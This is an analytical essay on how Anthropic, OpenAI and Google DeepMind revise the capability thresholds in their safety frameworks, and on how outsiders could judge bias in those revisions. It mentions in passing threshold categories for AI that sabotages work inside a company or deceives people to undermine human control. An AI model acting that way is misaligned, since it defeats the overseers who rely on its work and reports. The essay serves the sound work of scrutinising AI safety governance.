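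By early December the pledges had produced contracts and access, but apparently no major published findings. METR's November study of Anthropic came from an earlier arrangement. Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, forecasts and interviews over about 11 weeks, and METR was free to state its conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind those conclusions. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions, writing that publishing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and help other developers go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

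That is a serious reason, but the developer still chooses which evidence the public sees. METR, in a summary republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. It identified the redactions that mattered to its conclusions, so readers at least know where they are relying on that judgment.

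As the companies have described these assignments, none involves an outsider judging whether a company should change the wording of a threshold.

### The gap in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains detailed rules for outside review, but they cover Risk Reports rather than changes to thresholds. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and incentives to be candid, and Anthropic may redact their copy of a report only for legal reasons. They comment on the report's reasoning, the adequacy of its information and the redactions in the public version. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days, so they will normally arrive after its two senior officers have approved the report.

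The full review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trustees can also request a review. Anthropic has had parts of both its 2026 reports reviewed, although its policy describes the practice as an experiment.

The same two officers propose changes to the policy itself, and these changes need no outside review. A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." The reviewer could confirm that the board had approved a higher threshold without assessing whether the evidence supported it.

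This gap also affects the Risk Reports, because Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses its automated-research threshold. If the company raises that threshold, it delays mandatory outside review. In July, Anthropic narrowed its own duty to seek review by deciding that a steady pace of progress would not cross the threshold, and the policy did not require it to consult an outside reviewer first.

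A developer's changelog is not a substitute for independent evidence. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic's main version history did not explicitly mention that it had dropped a 2023 promise to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. A marked-up document linked from the same page did discuss the change, and the current changelog records a similar decision, but it was a journalist who brought the matter to public attention.

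### Who should decide whether a model has crossed the line

Critics of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement argue that an independent body should decide whether a model has met it. A model can meet the threshold by working as a superhuman research scientist, or by making AI progress five times faster for "several months". The framework specifies no test for the first condition. For the second, it doesn't define the unit of progress or say how many months "several" is. If it means six, OpenAI would make two and a half years of ordinary progress before the second condition was met.

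The measurements are also poor. The critics point out that even for the efficiency of training methods, one of the best-studied trends, the estimated doubling time ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Because the wording is so loose and the measurements so uncertain, whoever interprets the threshold largely decides how high it is. The critics would replace it with a requirement to halt once an outside body finds that a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months.

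Anterola and colleagues similarly argue for common minimum thresholds, because outsiders can't easily verify thresholds that depend on a company's private tests. Companies could still adopt stricter thresholds. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei now wants legislation that would let regulators block a model's training or release if they found the risk unacceptable.

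One reply is that outsiders know too little to decide, since METR's researchers disagreed even after 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the study that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Most of the relevant METR researchers had leaned towards the opposite conclusion about Anthropic's July models. But Anthropic's staff were also very uncertain, and developers can give outsiders more access.

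Evaluators' dependence on developers is harder to remedy. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that companies give it access and free model usage. An evaluator has a reason to be tactful if the company chose it and can decline to invite it back. A government body with a legal right to the data would be in a stronger position, as would an evaluator paid from a fund that all developers had to contribute to.

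Outsiders may also share one another's assumptions. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR then found a speedup of about 1.9 times. Had these researchers been the official judges, they might have begun more complacent than the company. This is a reason to consult several bodies that use different methods, and to let any one of them raise an alarm.

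These objections are stronger against giving one outside body the final word than against requiring a published opinion from it. An outside verdict would achieve little if the developer could escape it by rewriting the threshold. Outsiders therefore need a say in revisions too, and how much of a say they get should depend on what the revision does.

### How much independence to ask for

1. *A small clarification.* The developer should show both wordings to a qualified reader with no commercial ties to it, and ask for a case in which they give different results. This requires no new study and should take days. If the reader finds a model that the old wording covers and the new one doesn't, the developer should treat the revision as raising the threshold.

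2. *A lowered threshold.* The developer's own evidence is enough to act on. It usually loses money by tightening, so it has less reason to slant the evidence, and waiting for outsiders could leave a real danger unaddressed. Outside review can follow within a few months. The reviewers should check that the revision has not also raised the threshold for other models, as Anthropic's novel-weapons revision did.

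3. *A raised threshold.* The developer should have at least one substantial piece of evidence that outsiders produced and that doesn't share the main weaknesses of its own. Reviewers should see every relevant study, including those that the developer doesn't cite. Somebody other than the officers who propose the change should choose the reviewers, who should publish their opinion before it takes effect and say whether any redactions matter to it. If no such evidence exists, the developer should keep the old threshold, unless it can show that keeping it does nearly as much harm as wrongly raising it would.

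## Readiness to tighten as well as loosen

A developer may have a plausible argument each time it raises a threshold and still be biased, because it never looks for reasons to lower one. Reviewers who judge one revision at a time can miss this bias, so the developer's whole record of revisions is also worth checking for balance. An unbiased developer need not raise and lower thresholds equally often.

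### Beliefs should not drift in a known direction

The case for expecting balance rests on a rule of probability that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 essay. Before people see a piece of evidence, the average of the beliefs they might hold afterwards must equal their current belief.

The developer in the invented example put the chance of real danger at 20%. Its trial finds no uplift 95% of the time when there is none, and misses a real effect 20% of the time. The chance of a reassuring result is therefore

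*0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%*

A reassuring result would lower the developer's estimate to 5%, and an alarming one would raise it to 80%. Weighted by the probability of each result, the average is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%, the same as the developer's original estimate.

If the developer expected its estimate to average 10% after the trial, it would already have reason to estimate 10%. A developer that knows its research will leave it less worried on average should be less worried today. If it isn't, it must be planning to discount alarming results or not to look for them.

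The rule is about averages, so reassuring results can be more common than alarming ones. In this example, four in five results will typically be reassuring, but the rare alarming result has to change the estimate a lot. For ten separate dangers like this one, all ten results would be reassuring only 11% of the time.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned a related rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability *p*, and uncertainty by *p* × (1 − *p*). For someone who updates correctly, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. In the example, the average movement is 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.60², which equals 0.09. Uncertainty starts at 0.16 and averages 0.07 after the trial, so it also falls by 0.09.

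People who overreact to news change their estimates too much for the certainty they gain, and people who underreact change them too little. Suppose a developer's estimate drops from 20% to 15%, then 10%, then 5%. The total movement is only 3 × 0.05², or 0.0075, while uncertainty falls by about 0.11. One such case doesn't prove underreaction, because an alarming result elsewhere could make up the difference. But if the developer's estimates for dozens of dangers all fell this way, there would be no alarming results to make up the difference.

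This test requires the developer's probabilities before and after each study. The public has only the record of the developer's thresholds, which is harder to interpret.

### Cautious thresholds usually rise

Unlike a belief, a threshold can move in a predictable direction even when the research behind it is honest. A developer that sets one cautiously should expect to raise it as it learns more.

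Suppose researchers can place models on a scale of ability, and somewhere on it is the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The developer's best estimate of the danger point is 100, with a standard deviation of 20. It wants no more than a 5% chance that a model just under the threshold is already dangerous, so it puts the threshold at the 5th percentile:

*100 − 1.645 × 20 = 67*

Research then halves the standard deviation to 10. The best estimate may go up or down, but on average it stays at 100, so the new threshold will on average be

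*100 − 1.645 × 10 = 84*

The developer can predict this rise of about 17 points before the research begins. Raising the threshold to 84 straight away would still be wrong because, given what the developer knows now, there is a 21% chance that the danger point is below 84.

Some honest revisions will lower the threshold. The original variance (20², or 400) equals the variance that remains after the research (10², or 100) plus the variance of the change in the best estimate, so that change has a variance of 300 and a standard deviation of about 17.3. The threshold falls only if the best estimate drops by more than 16.5 points, which happens about 17% of the time. A developer that did this research for five unrelated thresholds would raise all five about 39% of the time (0.83⁵).

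If a biased developer would always raise all five thresholds and an honest one would do so 39% of the time, seeing five rises would favour bias over honesty by only 2.6 to 1 (1 ÷ 0.39). A record of mostly loosening is therefore weak evidence of bias.

How little it proves depends on how much the developer learned:

| Standard deviation after the research | Average new threshold | Chance that an honest revision lowers it | Chance that five unrelated thresholds all rise |
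|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 69 | 40% | 8% |
| 10 | 84 | 17% | 39% |
| 0 | 100 | 5% | 77% |

A developer that has learned a great deal can plausibly justify raising nearly all its thresholds. But when a developer revises its thresholds often after learning only a little, about two in five revisions should be reductions. Five increases in five revisions would then be about 12 times as likely from a biased developer as from an unbiased one.

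The argument also depends on the threshold having started low. If the developer had set it at its best estimate of 100, honest research would lower it as often as raise it, and five rises in a row would happen only 3% of the time. A company that uses this defence should be able to show that it left a margin. Anthropic can do so in part. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the threshold. But Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and it dropped the number because the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

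Readers could judge a revision much better if developers published the best estimate and the uncertainty separately. Suppose a threshold rises from 67 to 84. If the standard deviation has fallen from 20 to 10, the best estimate hasn't changed. If the standard deviation is still 20, the best estimate must have risen to about 117, so the developer is claiming that danger begins at a higher level than it thought. Revisions to the best estimate should be as likely to lower it as to raise it.

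OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a cap on superhuman AI that could move as people's own abilities grow and as confidence in safety techniques increases. It is reasonable for a cautious limit to start low and rise with confidence. But both conditions would loosen the cap, and OpenAI should also say what loss of confidence would tighten it.

### Revisions since 2023

The table covers the main changes to thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI, and two thresholds that Google DeepMind added. A change is marked "doubtful" if its direction depends on how one reads the old text, or if it loosened the threshold for some models and tightened it for others.

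| Date | Old wording | New wording | Direction | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Oct 2024 | Early signs of autonomous replication require stronger safeguards | A checkpoint that prompts more testing | Loosened | Abilities at this level don't need those safeguards |
| Oct 2024 | None | AI that significantly advances AI development | Tightened | Progress could outpace testing |
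| Mar 2025 | None | Substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Tightened | To clarify what needs more than ASL-3 |
| Mar 2025 | Automating entry-level research and dramatic acceleration grouped together | Two separate levels | Doubtful | As above |
| Feb 2026 | Automating entry-level AI research | None | Loosened | General rewrite |
| Feb 2026 | Weapons thresholds include nuclear and radiological weapons | Chemical and biological weapons only | Loosened | None that GovAI could find |
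| Feb 2026 | Help to state weapons programmes | Help with novel weapons, whoever the attacker is | Doubtful | General rewrite |
| Feb 2026 | None | AI with the access and ability to sabotage important work | Tightened | Sabotage could make a later catastrophe more likely |
| Apr 2026 | Doubling progress, which could mean capabilities or productivity | Capabilities only | Doubtful | Clarification |
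| May 2026 | Significant help with novel weapons | Replacing a scarce specialist | Doubtful, but loosened for current models | To fit the threat model better |
| Jul 2026 | Unclear whether AI-driven gains count if the overall pace stays steady | They don't count | Doubtful | To capture the start of runaway self-improvement |
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| After 2023 | Hacking example that mentions doubled productivity | No figure | Doubtful | Unknown, according to Jackson and colleagues |
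| Apr 2025 | Persuasion strong enough to move almost anyone | None | Loosened | Doesn't fit the definition of severe harm |
| Apr 2025 | Thresholds cover nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replication | Research areas without thresholds | Loosened | Threat models still in development |
| Apr 2025 | Low, Medium, High and Critical levels | High and Critical only | Doubtful | Clearer levels tied to commitments |
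| **Google DeepMind** | | | | |
| Feb 2025 | None | AI able to undermine human control by deception | Tightened | A risk the first version left out |
| Sep 2025 | None | AI able to manipulate people harmfully on a large scale | Tightened | Research on manipulation by AI |

Google DeepMind also reworded existing thresholds in the same updates, so its two rows say nothing about its overall balance.

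The March 2025 additions, in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, show that companies sometimes undersell a tightening. Anthropic described the update as "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds needed stronger safeguards, although it included a new weapons threshold. In the same version, Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. This replaced its promise to define each safety level in advance, which it dropped because its thresholds did not fall naturally into levels.

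OpenAI's removal of persuasion attracted the most attention. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. These safeguards apply to a released model and don't establish when a model is too persuasive to release. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but finds OpenAI's argument unconvincing. Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Both companies had access to much the same public research, so their disagreement is probably about which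 harms a framework should cover.

OpenAI's removal of its two lowest levels matters less, because every serious model was already at least Medium and OpenAI could release a Medium model anyway. Mowshowitz still regrets the change, because the full scale helped people compare models that were not yet dangerous.

### What the record supports

The clear cases are balanced between loosening and tightening. Anthropic did each three times. OpenAI loosened twice and never clearly tightened, but both changes came from a single update, so they are hardly independent.

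The balance between tightening and loosening depends on counting new thresholds. Every clear tightening in the table adds a threshold on a new subject, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has simply lowered an existing threshold. New frameworks are bound to gain thresholds as companies think of more dangers, so these additions are weak evidence that a company would lower an existing one.

Anthropic made eight changes to existing thresholds. If all eight counted as rises, an honest developer that had learned a lot would produce that record about 22% of the time (0.83⁸), so the evidence for bias would be at most about 4.5 to 1. The real figure is lower, because some of the eight may not be rises and four concern automated research.

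The percentile argument does not justify the April and July 2026 revisions. Each time, Anthropic chose the looser of the possible meanings of its own text, without having published research that reduced uncertainty about the danger. If each choice were a fair coin toss, both would come out looser a quarter of the time, so this too is weak evidence of bias, and Anthropic may have meant the looser version all along. A third choice in the same direction would be stronger evidence.

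Anthropic also has a reason to tighten this threshold. According to UA.News, it told investors that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration in its own progress straight away, and might not recognise one in time in future. It therefore needs an earlier warning. If the policy update it is considering adds an earlier threshold for automated research, that would be better evidence of its willingness to tighten as well as loosen thresholds than adding one on a new subject.

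OpenAI has a similar opportunity as it rewrites its framework. Constantin reported that the company says the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. The Hugging Face breach provides at least one argument for lowering a threshold so that it covers groups of agents that are more dangerous together than alone. If OpenAI rejects that argument, it should explain why.

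### The study of weakened commitments

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which looks at revisions across the industry. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

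They also examined how the scores changed when revisions made commitments weaker or less specific. They concluded that some commitments "appear to have weakened over time, without clear justification." They argue that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from backsliding without a changelog that gives reasons. OpenAI's removal of the hacking figure fits this description, as does Anthropic's removal of nuclear and radiological weapons, which came after the study.

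Stelling, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what their documents promise, that their scores reflect whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgment. The criteria cover far more than thresholds, including audits, security and the role of the board, so the finding does not show how many thresholds companies raised. They also treat a loss of specificity as a weakness. That is fair for accountability, but a company that replaces a number with a description may have kept the threshold just as strict.

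The study found a lack of published reasons, but the companies may have had reasons they didn't publish. No law required them to explain their early revisions, and an honest company could easily have neglected to do so. California and the EU Code now call for explanations, so a company that gives none for its next revision will look worse than it would have in 2024.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies state the probability and severity of harm they will accept. This would also help with the percentile problem, because readers could check whether a higher threshold still keeps risk within a fixed limit. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining such a limit.

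### A delay without an incident

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. The company delayed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage, from November to January. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Anthropic was using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions), and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

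This change tightened safeguards but didn't make any model subject to a capability threshold sooner, so it doesn't belong in the table. A loosening in May 2025 doesn't belong there either, because it also changed only safeguards. Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that attackers were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal one.

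The delay is still evidence about Anthropic's willingness to tighten when nothing has gone wrong. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are ready. The post adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October 26 share prospectus, and that it kept releasing products on time. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

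The delay was probably real, but its cost is uncertain, and investors may have liked the announcement. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders could learn more from a standard they could check, such as a published list of what had to be in place before training began.

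### Tightenings that cost nothing

If the public judged developers by counting tightenings, developers could easily inflate the count. Suppose a company raises its weapons threshold so that its next three models no longer need filters. In the same update, it adds a threshold for AI that can run a national power grid without human help, which it doesn't expect to build for a decade. The changelog lists one loosening and one tightening, but three models have lost their filters and none has gained any.

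A company can also lower a threshold that all its models have already passed, or attach a new threshold to measures it already planned. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is better than that because it already applies to models the company sells. But Anthropic's own commitment for models past this threshold is to describe their capabilities, its monitoring and the risk in its Risk Reports. Anthropic recommends a stronger requirement for the industry, which is to make a convincing argument that a company's models will not carry out such sabotage. It expects to meet this requirement but doesn't guarantee it.

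Readers should therefore judge each revision by its effects. With every revision, the developer could publish a short list of the current and planned models it would affect and the safeguards each would gain or lose. In the example above, readers could see the trick immediately from such a list.

Tightening a threshold can be valuable even if it affects no current model, because thresholds are meant to get developers ready before a dangerous model exists. The value depends on whether a model could plausibly reach the threshold within the next few years, and whether the developer would then have to do something demanding. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for help to state weapons programmes met at least the first condition, but Anthropic replaced it after eleven months, so it had little time to make a difference.

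### Why thresholds get unequal attention

A developer may also favor loosening even if all its arguments are sound. Suppose it has ten thresholds, of which three are too strict, three are too loose and four are about right. The strict ones delay products, so customers complain and managers order a review, but the loose ones draw no complaints until something goes wrong. If the developer reviews only the thresholds that delay its products, it will correctly raise the three strict ones and leave the three loose ones unchanged.

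Anthropic's 2025 promise to reconsider its whole list of thresholds addresses this problem, because the list includes thresholds that nobody has complained about. A developer could go further by assigning one team to find dangers that its thresholds miss, with as much time and data as the people who look for false alarms. It could then publish the proposals it rejected as well as those it adopted. A developer that considered ten proposals to tighten its thresholds and rejected them all for good reasons would be more credible than one that had never received any.

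### Equal attention and unequal burdens

Developers can be equally ready to tighten and loosen while still requiring more evidence to loosen, because the two demands apply to different steps. A developer should first estimate the danger in the same way whatever the results, and only then consider which mistake would do more harm. The second step is why the developer in the invented example needed evidence of 25 to 1 to drop its safeguards but only 2 to 1 to add them for another danger.

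The trial in that example favours harmlessness by 4.75 to 1 if it finds no uplift, and danger by 16 to 1 if it finds some. An even-handed developer uses those ratios whichever result it gets, while a biased one accepts a small trial that finds no uplift but calls a trial of the same size unreliable when it finds some. Reviewers can guard against this bias by judging a study's methods with the results hidden.

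A heavier burden of proof for loosening also means that honest revisions will lean more towards loosening. With a danger point of 100 ± 20, a 5% cutoff put the threshold at 67. If wrongly loosening is 99 times as bad as wrongly tightening, the cutoff is 1% and the threshold starts at about 53. Research that halves the uncertainty then raises the threshold to 77 on average, and only about 9% of honest revisions lower it. The more cautious a developer was at the start, the less anyone should infer from its having mostly loosened since.

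Developers should not exaggerate alarming evidence out of caution either. If a developer treated every incident as stronger evidence than it was because tightening seemed the safer mistake, its estimates of danger would predictably drift upward, just as a careless company's drift downward. It would also count the harm from a mistake twice, once when it estimated the danger and again when it chose the cutoff.

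## Settling a revision before seeing the new model's results

A developer that weighs evidence fairly can still undermine a threshold by revising it after seeing a new model's results. Suppose a company has said that any model scoring 60 or more on a test of weapons knowledge needs filters. Its new model scores 62, and the company then decides that the threshold should have been 70. The model is now below the threshold, but the company could have picked a number above any score.

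Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of scoring below 60 and a harmless one has a 90% chance. If the company fixed the threshold at 60 in advance, a harmless model is nine times as likely as a dangerous one to score below it. If the company always puts the threshold just above the latest score, every model scores below it, so doing so is no evidence of harmlessness. The score is still as informative, and a reader who knows it can ignore the threshold. But companies often publish a verdict based on many tests and much judgment, and readers who can't redo that judgment have to rely on the verdict.

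The same difficulty arises when a company applies a threshold without naming a figure in advance. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its novel-weapons threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, partly because no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but he asks what higher number would have changed the verdict, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether 30 days would have been enough.

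### Using the same evidence twice

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem, in which someone adjusts a theory to fit the facts and then cites those facts in its favour. John Worrall argues that a fact supports a theory only if nobody used it to construct the theory, a condition known as use-novelty. The fact doesn't have to be new. Einstein's general relativity explained a slight drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. The drift still supported the theory, because Einstein had not tuned any number in the theory to match it.

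By this standard, a developer may revise a threshold after testing a new model, provided the test results didn't influence where it set the threshold. For example, it might have relied entirely on a laboratory trial that used other models. But outsiders can't see what the developer relied on, so a revision is much easier to trust if its publication date shows that it came before the tests.

Deborah Mayo, another philosopher of science, thinks use-novelty is too strict. In her view, a claim has passed a severe test when the test would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. People can sometimes meet that condition while using the same data to form a claim and to test it. When a teacher calculates a class's average exam score, the average fits the scores perfectly because it came from them, and nobody doubts it.

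Under Mayo's condition, a developer can defend a late revision by showing that it would have kept or lowered the threshold if the new model had been dangerous. The developer could show this with a large trial in which beginners failed even with the new model's help, because a dangerous model would probably have produced a different result. It usually can't show this by arguing that the old wording missed the real threat, because it could have made the same argument about a dangerous model.

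### Hiding the answer

Physicists guard against wishful thinking by hiding the result from themselves while they decide how to calculate it. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his calculation depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to set the angle near 340 degrees and measured it exactly only after finishing the rest of the analysis, so he couldn't steer the analysis towards the answer he expected. In modern versions of this method, called blind analysis, a computer may add a secret number to the result, and the team removes that number after settling its methods.

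A developer could likewise have the people who write its thresholds publish the new wording before they see any results from the new model. This would be hard at Anthropic, where the two officers who propose changes to the policy also make the final decision on risk assessments.

If the results already exist, the developer could mix them with several invented sets. The writers would draft the new wording and decide which sets cross the threshold before learning which set was real, so they couldn't tailor the wording to clear the new model. This works only if the writers haven't used the model themselves, which is unlikely at a company whose staff test its models every day.

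### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025, when all the company's models were still under its basic ASL-2 safeguards. On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

The revision weakened the security part of ASL-3, which is meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. The earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats Anthropic had to protect against. The new text excluded all insiders compromised by a state, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for anyone else. This changed a safeguard standard rather than a capability threshold, but the order of events matters for safeguards too, because a company that knows how good its security is can write a standard that its security meets.

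On weapons, Anthropic reasonably argued that attackers were more likely to use a jailbreak than to steal the weights. In the changelog, it also argued that the danger from automated research was a model sabotaging work inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on theft. If so, it is odd that the policy made ASL-3 security, which protects against theft, one of only two requirements for a model that could automate entry-level research.

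Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected publicly the day after the release. He pointed out that the exclusion covered employees with access to systems that process the weights, and that outsiders didn't know how many employees had such access. He also objected to the timing. He argued that much of the value of a published policy is that people can criticise it in advance and push for a better one, and that a last-minute change leaves them no time for this. He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes weaken a policy just before it applies, but thought this should count against the company by default, especially without a good explanation. Anthropic had explained the change but had not said why it came so late.

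One reader replied that companies understand a risk better as it gets closer, so even an unbiased company would sometimes conclude at the last minute that a lower standard was enough. He conceded that outsiders can't easily tell this from bias, and suggested that companies commit to a public comment period, even a short one, before a change takes effect.

Anthropic could also have kept the old standard instead of rewriting it. Its policy says that if a model needs ASL-3 safeguards and the company can't put them in place immediately, it will act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Anthropic could have announced that it did not yet meet the part of the standard about insiders and explained why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable. If its reasons were good, this would have done it little harm beyond some embarrassment.

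### The automated-research threshold in April and July

Anthropic's revisions of its automated-research threshold in 2026 did change a capability threshold. Version 3.1 of its policy, of April 2, chose between two meanings of "two years of progress in one", and version 3.4, of July 8, excluded a case in which AI speeds up progress but other factors cancel out the gain. The full texts show that the July revision went further than that. (The threshold can also be met by a model that replaces the company's research staff, and that part did not change.)

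| | April: version 3.1 | July: version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress must be twice as fast as | the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | that pace, and also the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help |
| If the trend continues | it "could lead to" even greater acceleration | it "seems likely to lead to" even greater acceleration |
| Role of automation | plausibly a substantial cause | unchanged |

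Both changes make the threshold harder to meet, and nothing in the table makes it easier. Any situation that meets the July text therefore also meets the April text, so the July revision either raised the threshold or left it in place.

An invented scale of AI capability shows the effect of the second comparison. Suppose the fastest sustained pace without AI's help was 10 points a year:

| Expected pace now without AI | Actual pace | Twice as fast under the April text? | Twice as fast under the July text? |
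|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 16 | Yes | No |

The second row is the case Anthropic described in its changelog, in which AI tools only restore the old pace of progress after, for example, chips become scarce. Anthropic argued that a steady pace is not a sign of runaway progress. The April text may not have covered this case anyway, because it also required that the trend could lead to greater acceleration.

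In the third row, AI has doubled the pace, and progress is 60% faster than it has ever been without AI. The new text excludes this case too, but Anthropic's argument about a steady pace doesn't justify excluding it. If the company thinks a 60% increase is also too small to matter, it should give a separate reason.

Under the July text, the threshold also depends more on what caused earlier progress. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August Risk Report that factors other than AI caused its 2025 speedup. If that faster pace lasted for three generations of models, the minimum in the policy, it could count as the fastest pace without AI's help, and AI would have to double it to reach the threshold. If AI had caused the speedup, the older, slower pace would remain the baseline. The wording allows this reading whether or not Anthropic has ever applied it that way, so the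 company's view of what caused the speedup could determine how high the threshold is.

### What Anthropic knew when it revised the threshold

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, five days after the first revision. *Overview*, an online summary of the card, reports that progress on an index of AI capabilities had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when one dates the start of the acceleration. Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not been crossed, but was less confident of this than it had been for earlier models.

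So the meaning that Anthropic chose in April did not obviously let it avoid the threshold. A measure of capabilities already suggested a doubling on some readings, and the verdict depended on what had caused the faster progress. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes a passage in which Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people involved. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly," because the details were sensitive.

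The July revision came a week before July 15. METR later judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold as of that date. METR's figure of 1.97 was so close to 2 that small changes in the wording could matter. By the time of the revision, Anthropic had also heard an outside criticism that pointed the other way. In a May review of the company's February report, METR (2026) objected that the report's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

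Outsiders would need a verdict on the July models under both the April and July texts to tell whether the revision made any difference.

Anthropic later judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and had research abilities comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. In the card for Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, Anthropic still assessed the risk from automated research as low.

### The November determination

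Zinner compares successive versions of Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company changed its verdict. On November 2, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress," and removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

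Mythos 5.2 had come out the day before. In its system card, Anthropic found that the model had not met the threshold. It called this finding uncertain, but thought the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. Mowshowitz rejects the finding because METR had just estimated that Anthropic's progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before. But that estimate is of the company's pace, not of the single model the card assesses.

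The two documents are consistent, but together they leave a gap in the policy. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold, but the company has now declared the threshold met without naming such a model. Read literally, the policy might still not require the review. Anthropic should say whether it does, and which of its models it now treats as having crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic was still evaluating the implications when it filed.

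Version 3.4 still appears to be the policy's newest version as of early December 2026. On November 12, Zinner found nothing on the policy page more recent than the August Risk Report, and no separate announcement of the determination.

### Whether the order of events suggests bad faith

Revising a threshold five days before publishing a system card looks suspicious, but less so if the company releases models often. If a company releases a model every six weeks and revises its policy on random dates, about 12% of its revisions will fall in the five days before a release (5 ÷ 42). If a dishonest company always revised its policy in that window, seeing one such revision would multiply the odds that a company is dishonest by about 8.

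However, an honest company's revision dates aren't random, because assessing a new model makes people reread the policy and notice what is wrong with it. If half of an honest company's revisions arise this way just before a release, the chance that a given revision has that timing rises to about 56%, and the ratio falls below 2 to 1. The weapons revision of May 26 fits this innocent explanation as well as the suspicious one, since Opus 4.8 was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new text.

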